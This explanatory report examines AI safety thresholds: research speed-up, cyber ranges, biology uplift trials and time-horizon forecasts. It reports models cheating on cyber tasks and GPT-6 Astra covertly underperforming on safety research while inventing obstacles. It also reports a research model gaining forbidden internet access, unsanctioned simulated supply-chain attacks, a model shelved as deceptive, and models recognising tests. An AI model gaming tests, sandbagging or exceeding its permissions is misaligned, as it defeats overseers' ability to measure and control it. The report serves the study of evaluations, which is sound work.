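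Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging, but she calls that figure very uncertain, and METR's doubts about staff surveys apply to the Anthropic estimate too. The result also depends heavily on the square root. If experiments mattered less than Cotra assumes, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

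Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried to infer the speed-up from the amount of code that Anthropic produces. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. One reader objected that AI had let their team test more product ideas, but the team still found good ones about as often as before. If Anthropic's researchers have the same experience, the company's code output could increase far more than its rate of progress.

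The worry is that AI progress could sustain itself, as a plasma does at ignition, if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner. In research, the equivalent of a plasma's energy losses would be the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. Lawson could calculate a plasma's losses from known physics, but nobody can yet calculate those for research. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so others cannot check it.

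### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. In an early amendment, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a second amendment, filed on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not base the decision on its observations of current models.

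According to a document published a day earlier with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic did not think this model met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the document covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also covers the progress Anthropic expects from later models.

Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. Including expectations helps give an early warning, since a company that waits for a full year of faster progress will have a much stronger model by the time it is sure. But outsiders cannot check an expectation as they could check a score. Anthropic has a commercial interest in releasing its models, so its announcement that it had met its own threshold is more credible than a company's claim that it does not expect to meet one.

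The announcement may also have come almost four months late, since according to METR the July models may already have crossed the threshold. At twice the normal speed, AI would have made nearly eight months' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more compute and to investment in its organisation.

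Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

Both statements can be true. AI may have started to make a larger difference after the October report, or it may have replaced other sources of progress without changing the overall rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have been speaking more loosely than his company's safety staff would. Because "substantially accelerating" has no number attached, his remark does not show whether Google DeepMind is any closer to its threshold.

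Gemini 4 Argon also shows that the cause of a high score determines whether it counts towards the threshold. The same improvement would have counted if AI had produced it. The company's own staff decide what caused the improvement, and they have most of the evidence.

### Is speed a good trigger?

A speed threshold is attractive mainly because it requires no theory of which abilities are dangerous. An auditor needs only a consistent scale and a period for comparison. An index that overstated every model's ability by 20 points would still give the right rate of progress.

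Anterola and colleagues also argue that faster progress may justify extra safety measures whatever its cause. Defences against cyberattacks or biological weapons take time to build, and if models improve twice as fast, defenders have half as long to prepare. On this view, a regulator could drop the requirement that AI cause the speedup, which would also end the disputes over whether 80% is the right figure. But a company could then cross the threshold by buying more chips. A small developer that caught up quickly by copying its competitors' methods might cross it too, even if its models were far behind the most capable ones.

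A speed threshold can also miss a lot of progress. If a company kept up Mythos Preview's rate for a whole year, it would gain about 44 points. The common threshold is about 20 points in three months, so the company could gain more than twice that many points without ever crossing it, and its models might acquire a dangerous ability along the way.

Measured rates also lag behind events. Mythos Preview's score of 161 reflected research that Anthropic had done without the model. If the model then sped up research, the effect would appear only in later models' scores. Anterola and colleagues consider this lag acceptable for a minimum threshold, because a company that crosses it has probably started to move even faster. The lag is a more serious weakness in an early warning. NIF's yield grew slowly for years before it jumped in a single experiment, so a threshold based on its growth would have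 been crossed only when the fuel ignited.

Because the calculation uses release dates, a developer could also make its progress look slower by keeping a model to itself for a few extra months. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model first becomes available inside the company, but companies do not always publish that date. Scores also depend on elicitation. If newer models benefit more from extra computing power or better software during a test, testers who provide little of either will underestimate the acceleration.

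These problems would matter more if companies or governments used an index to limit the pace of AI development. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the article in which Kaplan criticised a limit on pretraining loss, compares models' capabilities on a composite index. The index has a clear advantage over loss. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but were 15.5 points apart on the index, nearly a year of progress at the baseline of 16.4 points a year. A limit on the index would have counted that improvement whether it came from compute, algorithms or reinforcement learning.

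Such a limit would also give companies a reason to want low scores on the index, whereas they now benefit from high ones, which attract customers and investors. They might test their models with poor tools, pick benchmarks on which progress was slow, or leave out their best internal models. An auditor would therefore have to run the tests and know when each internal model was ready. METR had access to benchmark scores for some unreleased models during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, but only because the company agreed, and Anthropic could still decide which of the supporting figures METR published.

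## Tests of dangerous capabilities as safety triggers

A speed threshold can show that models are improving unusually fast, but not what they can now do. Evaluators can test that directly by giving a model a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and seeing whether it succeeds. This is the nearest thing AI has to a breakeven experiment in fusion, where researchers measure the energy released instead of inferring it from the condition of the fuel.

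### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. Their weaknesses form a chain, so a model has to exploit one before it can reach the next. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking over all of it, and would take people about 20 hours. The model works alone and may use up to 100 million tokens. Only an attempt that gets through all 32 steps counts as a completion.

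The table shows results from AISI and from Anterola and colleagues. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each completion rate.

| Model | Average steps | Full completions | True completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (10 million tokens) | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
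| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the range, but they give only a rough idea of how often. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's completion rate as below 5%, but establishing that would take 59 failures in a row, not ten. The rise from 3 to 6 completions is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time by chance. AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the early version of Mythos Preview never completed it, while the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The same article credits GPT-5.5 with 3 completions of The Last Ones instead of 2.

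Completions also arrive suddenly, because a model must succeed at all 32 steps to finish. If its chance of success were the same at every step, its chance of finishing would be that number raised to the 32nd power. At 90% per step it would finish about 3% of the time, at 96.3% about 30%, and at 98.4% about 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the pattern resembles laser fusion, where the yield stays low until the fuel is nearly ready to ignite. The average number of steps completed, which corresponds to ITFX, had reached 16 with Opus 4.6 two months before any model finished.

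Anterola and colleagues propose the completion itself as a trigger. Under their rule, a developer would have to add safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, which they define as an exact confidence interval whose lower end is above zero. They want to stop a single lucky run from triggering the rule, but one success is enough to put the lower end above zero. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that finishes 3% of the time has a 26% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues do insist that evaluators fix the number of attempts, the software and the token budget in advance. The budget matters too, because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

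The Last Ones leaves out much of what an attacker would face in a well-run company. It has no security staff who might notice the attack and no defensive software, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. It also begins after the attacker has got into the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but that it was unknown whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

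### A harder range, solved at the first attempt

AISI said in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models. It then spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The range has stronger security controls, and its builders left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run that finished.

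That was 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The same models would presumably find The Last Ones easy, so it has probably stopped being useful for testing frontier models less than a year after a model first completed it.

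A range can still measure progress after models start completing it, though, unlike a saturated set of exam questions. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429 worth of computing to solve Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. Time and cost can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%, much as NIF's gain kept rising after ignition. They also matter for safety, because more people can afford to repeat a cheaper attack.

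Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the limits of the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but nobody watching it, one important Windows defence was turned off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services and none of the old, forgotten systems that real companies accumulate. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Most of these conditions made the attack easier, but old systems and careless users might have made it easier still. AISI also thought that better software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

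AISI's shorter cyber tasks have also become too easy to measure the full ability of the most capable models. Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the cap to compare models across years and acknowledges that it understates what they can do. Tests that track a trend should therefore put every model under the same modest conditions, while tests for a safety trigger should measure the best performance anyone can get from a model.

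Companies that test models commercially have had the same problem. David Slater of Armadin, a security company, told Axios that its AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that the field was still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) also reports that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. Classifying the tests keeps the questions out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

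### From a result to a threshold

Zero Energy matches the wording of a company threshold unusually closely. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets given only a high-level desired goal". AISI gave the models only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the Critical level.

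The same results would be harder to use at the other two large developers. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", so somebody has to estimate what attackers would do with the model. Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic said it did not know whether a single cyberattack could cause a catastrophe, which it defines as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. No past attack had come close. One company could therefore treat a completed range as crossing its highest threshold, while Anthropic had no formal threshold to apply.

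### Biology and the line at 2

Evaluators test only parts of the process of making a biological weapon, because a real attempt would involve months of laboratory work with dangerous material and no responsible organisation would run one. They use written questions, computer-based tasks and trials in which people plan harmless projects that demand similar skills.

Written and computer-based tests were the first to lose their value because they suit models that have absorbed much of the scientific literature. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. This is strong evidence about knowledge and computer analysis, but much weaker evidence about whether a novice could do the laboratory work, which also depends on equipment, materials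 and practical skill.

Uplift trials come closer to the question in companies' policies. Evaluators usually divide the score people get with the model by the score they get without it. Anthropic's expert trials produced uplifts of 1.82 and 1.97, below the threshold of 2 that the company had set beforehand. The assessment of its next model came out lower.

A trial would have to be very large to distinguish an uplift of 1.97 from one of 2. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people work without a model and score 30 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread between people) of 12. Another ten work with the model and average 59, with a standard deviation of 15. The uplift is 59/30, or 1.97, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.6. With the same standard deviations, evaluators would need nearly 3,800 people in each group to show that the true uplift was below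 2 when they measured 1.97. Even with a measured uplift of 1.82, they would need about 100 in each. A drop in measured uplift from one model to the next could easily come from different participants or stricter graders.

The ratio also has an upper limit. If people without the model score 55 out of 100, even a perfect score with it gives an uplift of only 1.82, so no model could reach 2. An uplift below the threshold may therefore mean that the task was too easy for the control group.

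Anthropic has since described its thresholds in words. CB-1 covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

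*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it points out that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. No outside organisation had checked the judgement. The reviewers also estimated that, in one automated test, people had 2 to 10 times the resources given to the model, so the model's score may have been too low.

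In November, Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But the graders gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, because the model kept misjudging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

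Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model has not reached CB-2 but doubts that the method will catch the model that finally does. He also complains that Anthropic does not state what result would have changed its mind. This complaint is fair, because an improvement from 8.4 to 15 days looks large and 3 out of 10 looks low, and without a number set in advance a reader cannot tell which result should have decided the matter.

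Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new weapons, which used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who want to build them and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models may well have met the old one. The new wording may describe the danger better, since the scarcity of experts is the main limit on developing new weapons. But a company that changes a threshold as its models approach it invites the same suspicion as Helion did when it redefined the goal for Polaris.

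### Estimating harm instead of ability

Anterola and colleagues want to compare companies' thresholds by translating them into expected harm. For each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. In an invented example, criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000, so the expected harm is $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, of which AI added $200 million. Anterola and colleagues then multiply this added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for access limited to vetted users, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the model and remove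 its safeguards. If vetting lowered the factor to 0.1, the added harm in the example would fall to $20 million.

In cybersecurity, researchers can check such a calculation against experience, because attacks happen constantly. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. A 2026 estimate that also counts unreported losses and defence spending puts the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Assumptions that implied $20 trillion would clearly be wrong. If AI adds a lot of harm, later surveys should show it.

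The estimates are still rough. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, and they use success on a range as a stand-in for real-world success. Under their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. They describe such figures as illustrative. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which applies to a single incident, not a yearly total.

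For biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number. The formula is the same, but there are hardly any attacks to count. One attempt a year with a 1% chance of success and one attempt a decade with a 10% chance both lead to one success a century on average, and we cannot tell from the historical record which is closer to the truth. We cannot tell the average rate of success from it either. The chance of seeing no catastrophic attacks in 50 years would be 61% if they happened once a century on average and 95% if they happened once in 1,000 years, so half a century without one is consistent with both rates, although the expected harm differs tenfold.

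Biological thresholds therefore depend on whether each stage succeeds. Evaluators can test part of this and rely on expert opinion for the rest. The calculation is still useful for showing which evidence is missing.

### Systems that react to being measured

Unlike a plasma, a model can recognise a test and behave differently, and it can also look for ways around the task.

Some of this behaviour raises scores. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models for rule-breaking on cyber tasks that each had clear rules and an intended solution. All five used shortcuts or prohibited actions in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If graders count such runs as successes, they overestimate the skill the test is meant to measure. But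 getting around the rules can itself be a dangerous skill, so discarding these runs also loses information.

Trying to get the best performance from a model can make it cheat more. Anthropic used software that repeatedly encouraged Claude Opus 4.5 to keep trying on a programming task. This often led the model to break the task's instructions, and the automatic grader did not reject the results. Anthropic concluded that the scores on two versions of the task reflected both ability and willingness to break the rules, and stopped relying on them.

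A model that recognises a test could also score lower by hiding what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limits of its safety case that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. AISI cites models' growing awareness of evaluations as a reason for caution about its own sabotage tests.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) provides direct evidence that a model can do worse work without admitting it. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. Researchers then gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 10% of the graded items when they presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as research to improve AI's capabilities. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

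The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. Instead, the model did the work badly without saying so, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause.

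The finding shows that the description of a task can change a score by more than a third. If a developer had set a threshold at 13%, the model would have crossed it under only one of the two descriptions. These were research tasks, so the finding does not show that GPT-6 Astra hides its ability in tests of cyberattacks or biology. But tests of dangerous capabilities are especially exposed to this problem, because a model may have doubts about those tasks. If it fails one, it could lack the ability or it could have held back.

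OpenAI found the gap by running matched tasks, and other evaluators could do the same. They could present the same dangerous task as a safety test, a customer's request and an exercise, and base the trigger on the highest score. This would expose a model whose score depends on the task's stated purpose, but not one that recognised every version as a test.

### What made companies act in 2026

Companies took several costly safety measures in 2025 and 2026, and few of them followed from a score crossing a preset number.

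When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied protections designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training build weapons of mass destruction. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's description of this as a "precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic had not shown that the model could give this much help, but it applied the protections because it was no longer confident that the model couldn't.

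Anthropic did something similar for cybersecurity a year later, without a formal threshold. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the public version of the model passes questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, while a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers gets a version with fewer restrictions. The company expected the safeguards to catch some harmless requests but to activate in fewer than 5% of sessions. Critics had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

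OpenAI took its strongest measures after models had done something wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Axios had reported that OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Frontier training resumed without live internet access, and OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

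The September pause came after a model that was supposed to have no internet access obtained some. This trigger was clear enough that nobody had to estimate a probability or argue about a confidence interval before pausing. But it came late, because containment had already failed, and next time the consequences might be worse than limited internet access.

Testers can look for the same behaviour before it causes harm. After several models had attacked real systems during tests, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated systems to see whether it would go beyond its instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it went beyond them more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Such a test measures what a model tends to do, unlike a cyber range, which measures its ability to attack when told to.

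A test of behaviour also stopped a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

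In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and gave it the company's highest rating for cyber capability. The two decisions suggest that OpenAI treated dangerous ability as a reason for safeguards and unreliable behaviour as a reason not to release. That is defensible if the safeguards work, since a capable model that follows its instructions is easier to restrict than one that deceives its developers. But a clear result on a test of dangerous capabilities determined the conditions under which OpenAI sold the model and did not stop its release.

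### Fixed triggers or judgement

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a useful standard: a trigger should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has met it. "One completion in ten attempts with 100 million tokens" is specific enough, but "functionally substitute for scarce expertise" is not, because two panels of experts could disagree in good faith about the same trial.

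A fixed trigger also protects a company from its own commercial interests, because staff will find it harder to explain away a number they wrote down before seeing the results. Anterola and colleagues add that vague thresholds let a company with weak standards appear to match one with strict standards, which pressures the strict company to relax its own.

Judgement has advantages over fixed triggers when the measurement is poor. *Review of the CB risk determination* and Mowshowitz both reached the same conclusion as Anthropic about CB-2 by weighing evidence that no single score captured. Under a strict threshold of 2, an uplift of 1.97 would have counted as safe and 2.01 as dangerous, although the trials were too imprecise to distinguish them. Fixed triggers can also go off too easily. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of research tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.6, and the company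 reasonably looked at other evidence before deciding that the model could not replace a junior researcher.

A threshold can be based on a model's abilities or on the risk it creates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that abilities are easier to evaluate, which is why companies base their thresholds on them. Risk also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how well prepared the targets are, and someone still has to judge those when the ability is beyond doubt. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos Preview, notes that the company's February 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

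The stronger arrangement is to fix the trigger and leave the response open. If a model completes a range, or if an uplift trial can no longer rule out a ratio of 2, the developer would have to bring in outside reviewers and add temporary safeguards, and could relax them only by publishing its reasons. Under that rule, a ratio of 1.97 from a small trial would have counted as a trigger, because its confidence interval would almost certainly have included 2. The developer would then have a reason to run larger trials, since only a precise result could show that a model was below the threshold. If the developer instead had to act only after proving that a model was dangerous, it would benefit from small, noisy trials.

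No law yet imposes a common trigger of this kind. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own safety framework, so a company with a vague threshold is harder to penalise than one with a precise threshold.

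## Turning a metric into a date

A safety trigger needs to show only that a model has crossed a threshold. Planners often want to know in advance when that will happen, which takes more than a measurement. A dated forecast needs a threshold that matters, a trend towards it, and a reason to expect the trend to continue. If the measured quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate, the calculation is simple:

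time remaining = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Going from 10 to 80, for example, takes three doublings, or 18 months at one doubling every six months. The formula includes the threshold and the trend, but it doesn't show whether the trend will last.

### A fusion forecast made in 1995

Fusion's triple product once doubled about every 20 months. Wurzel and Hsu list a value of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ keV s/m³ for the Soviet tokamak T-3 in 1969 and 7.9 × 10²⁰ for Princeton's TFTR in February 1995, an increase of about 39,500 times. Transistor counts on computer chips doubled more slowly, about every two years, according to Our World in Data.

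TFTR was 1.9 doublings short of 2.9 × 10²¹, the ideal minimum for ignition, and 3.2 doublings short of 7.4 × 10²¹, the value projected for ITER. The table shows when a forecaster in 1995 would have expected a tokamak to reach each level. The expected date depends on which earlier machine the forecaster started the trend from.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Ideal minimum for ignition | ITER's projected level |
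|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, 1969 | 1.7 years | 1998 | 2000 |
| Alcator C (at MIT), 1984 | 3.9 years | 2002 | 2007 |
| JET, November 1991 | 8.8 years | 2011 | 2023 |

All these dates have passed, and no tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables has beaten TFTR's record. JET's experiments in 2021 and 2023 reached only 2.2 × 10²⁰ and 1.4 × 10²⁰. ITER plans to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039, 39 years after the date in the first row. Progress had already slowed by 1995, so a forecaster who looked only at recent results would have done better, but even the slowest trend gives a date 16 years too early.

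The stall may also explain why two fusion organisations give different time periods for the same progress. FuseNet, a European network for fusion education, reports a 10,000-fold increase in the triple product over 30 years, while ITER reports a 10,000-fold increase in performance over 50 years.

The three parts of the triple product show what went wrong. Between T-3 and TFTR, temperature rose about 140-fold and confinement time about 90-fold, while density only tripled. By 1995 TFTR's fuel was already hotter than a reactor needs, so further progress had to come from density and confinement. ITER's fuel should be less than half as hot as TFTR's but hold its heat 13 times as long, for 3.7 seconds instead of 0.28. That requires a much larger machine, and nobody had built one. The US government never built the successors to TFTR that it planned in 1976. Almost 40 years after JET opened, Inference's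 *The Quest for Fusion Energy* still described it as the most advanced magnetic machine in operation.

Chipmakers could pay for each new generation of chips by selling the previous one. Fusion laboratories earned nothing from a higher triple product, so the trend depended on governments paying for larger machines. Niek Lopes Cardozo, a fusion physicist quoted in ITER's *In terms of development, is fusion really different?*, estimated that fusion spending would have to double about every five years to bring fusion power to the grid before 2060. In 1995, a forecaster could have learned more from looking into who would fund the next tokamak than from fitting a better curve.

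The extrapolation also assumed that a tokamak would be the first machine to reach ignition. *Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* describes rapid progress from the 1960s to the 1990s, less steady growth afterwards, and then a large jump from NIF's lasers. No tokamak has reached ignition yet, but NIF did in 2021, so a forecast that some machine would ignite by 1998 was 23 years too early.

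### From 16 hours to a working month

Ordinary benchmarks do not allow this kind of calculation. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast scores for 2027 or 2035 models, because nobody has built tests hard enough to challenge them. The time horizon avoids this problem. According to Transformer, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

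Suppose the best model had a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, and the threshold is a working month of 167 hours. Reaching the threshold takes 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). The table shows how long that would take at METR's recent pace of 131 days per doubling and at the older pace of seven months. It also includes both ends of METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview.

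| Time horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Recent pace | Older pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 18 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 15 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |

The central estimates are June 2027 and March 2028, but the full range is October 2026 to September 2028. METR (2026) also gives the older pace as 196 days, which would shorten the 24 months to 22.

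METR's November update allows a rough check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, a working month is another 2.1 doublings away. AI would reach it in mid-2027 at the new pace or early 2028 at the older one, close to the central estimates above. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the agreement may be partly luck.

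Counting doublings also assumes that each one is about equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found this to be roughly true of METR's tasks above 30 minutes, which is reassuring for a forecast that starts at 16 hours. But the longest tasks in that suite took people about 30 hours, so the forecast's last two and a half doublings lie beyond the data. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no scale of AI ability has units of equal size. A trend that looks steady on one scale may speed up or flatten on another.

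AI companies have a better reason than fusion laboratories to expect their trend to continue, because customers pay for each new generation of models. But *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that companies can expand their computing power at the current rate for only a few more years, since doing so after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. It also suggests that the fast pace since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, which had a lot of room to grow because it started with a small share of training compute.

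METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It explains that the data cannot be used to predict when one will come, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the measurements lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off.

### Why a working month?

METR chose the working month as its milestone, but nobody has shown that anything dangerous happens at that point, and the important change might come sooner. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, by the METR researcher Cotra, notes that several people can rarely share a one-hour task, while a project that takes months can usually be divided into smaller jobs. If that were true of all long projects, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing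 the parts. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months. Still, she thinks the idea of a time horizon may start to break down at around 80 hours.

A mistaken forecast suggests the same. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models would need time horizons of about six months, or 1,000 working hours, to double the speed of AI companies' research. In November, when the best reported time horizon was about a week, or 40 working hours, METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic had stronger unreleased models and AI may not have caused all of the speed-up. But going from 40 to 1,000 hours takes 4.6 doublings, more than the whole distance in the example above. Someone could have predicted the trend in time horizons perfectly and still expected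 the speed-up more than a year too late.

However, a model that reaches 167 hours on METR's tasks may still be unable to do a month of ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capability index. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based time horizons and OpenAI's internal ones, and also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations predicted. Even if the gap stayed constant, it would add five doublings, or about 22 months at the recent pace.

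The threshold is easier to defend as a reason to rethink a plan, because nobody has to show that a model that reaches it is dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, proposes that once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, governments revise any plan that assumes slow progress.

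### An audit of the evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, so Costa audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 of them closed and 35 open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. It also covers 12 benchmark versions and 144 events, such as releases, test results and corrections.

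Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. The audit has no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. A forecast that more compute will bring longer time horizons therefore has to be based on seven systems released close together. Forecasters can still extrapolate time horizons by release date, as in the example above, but that trend does not show what would happen if companies stopped buying more computing power.

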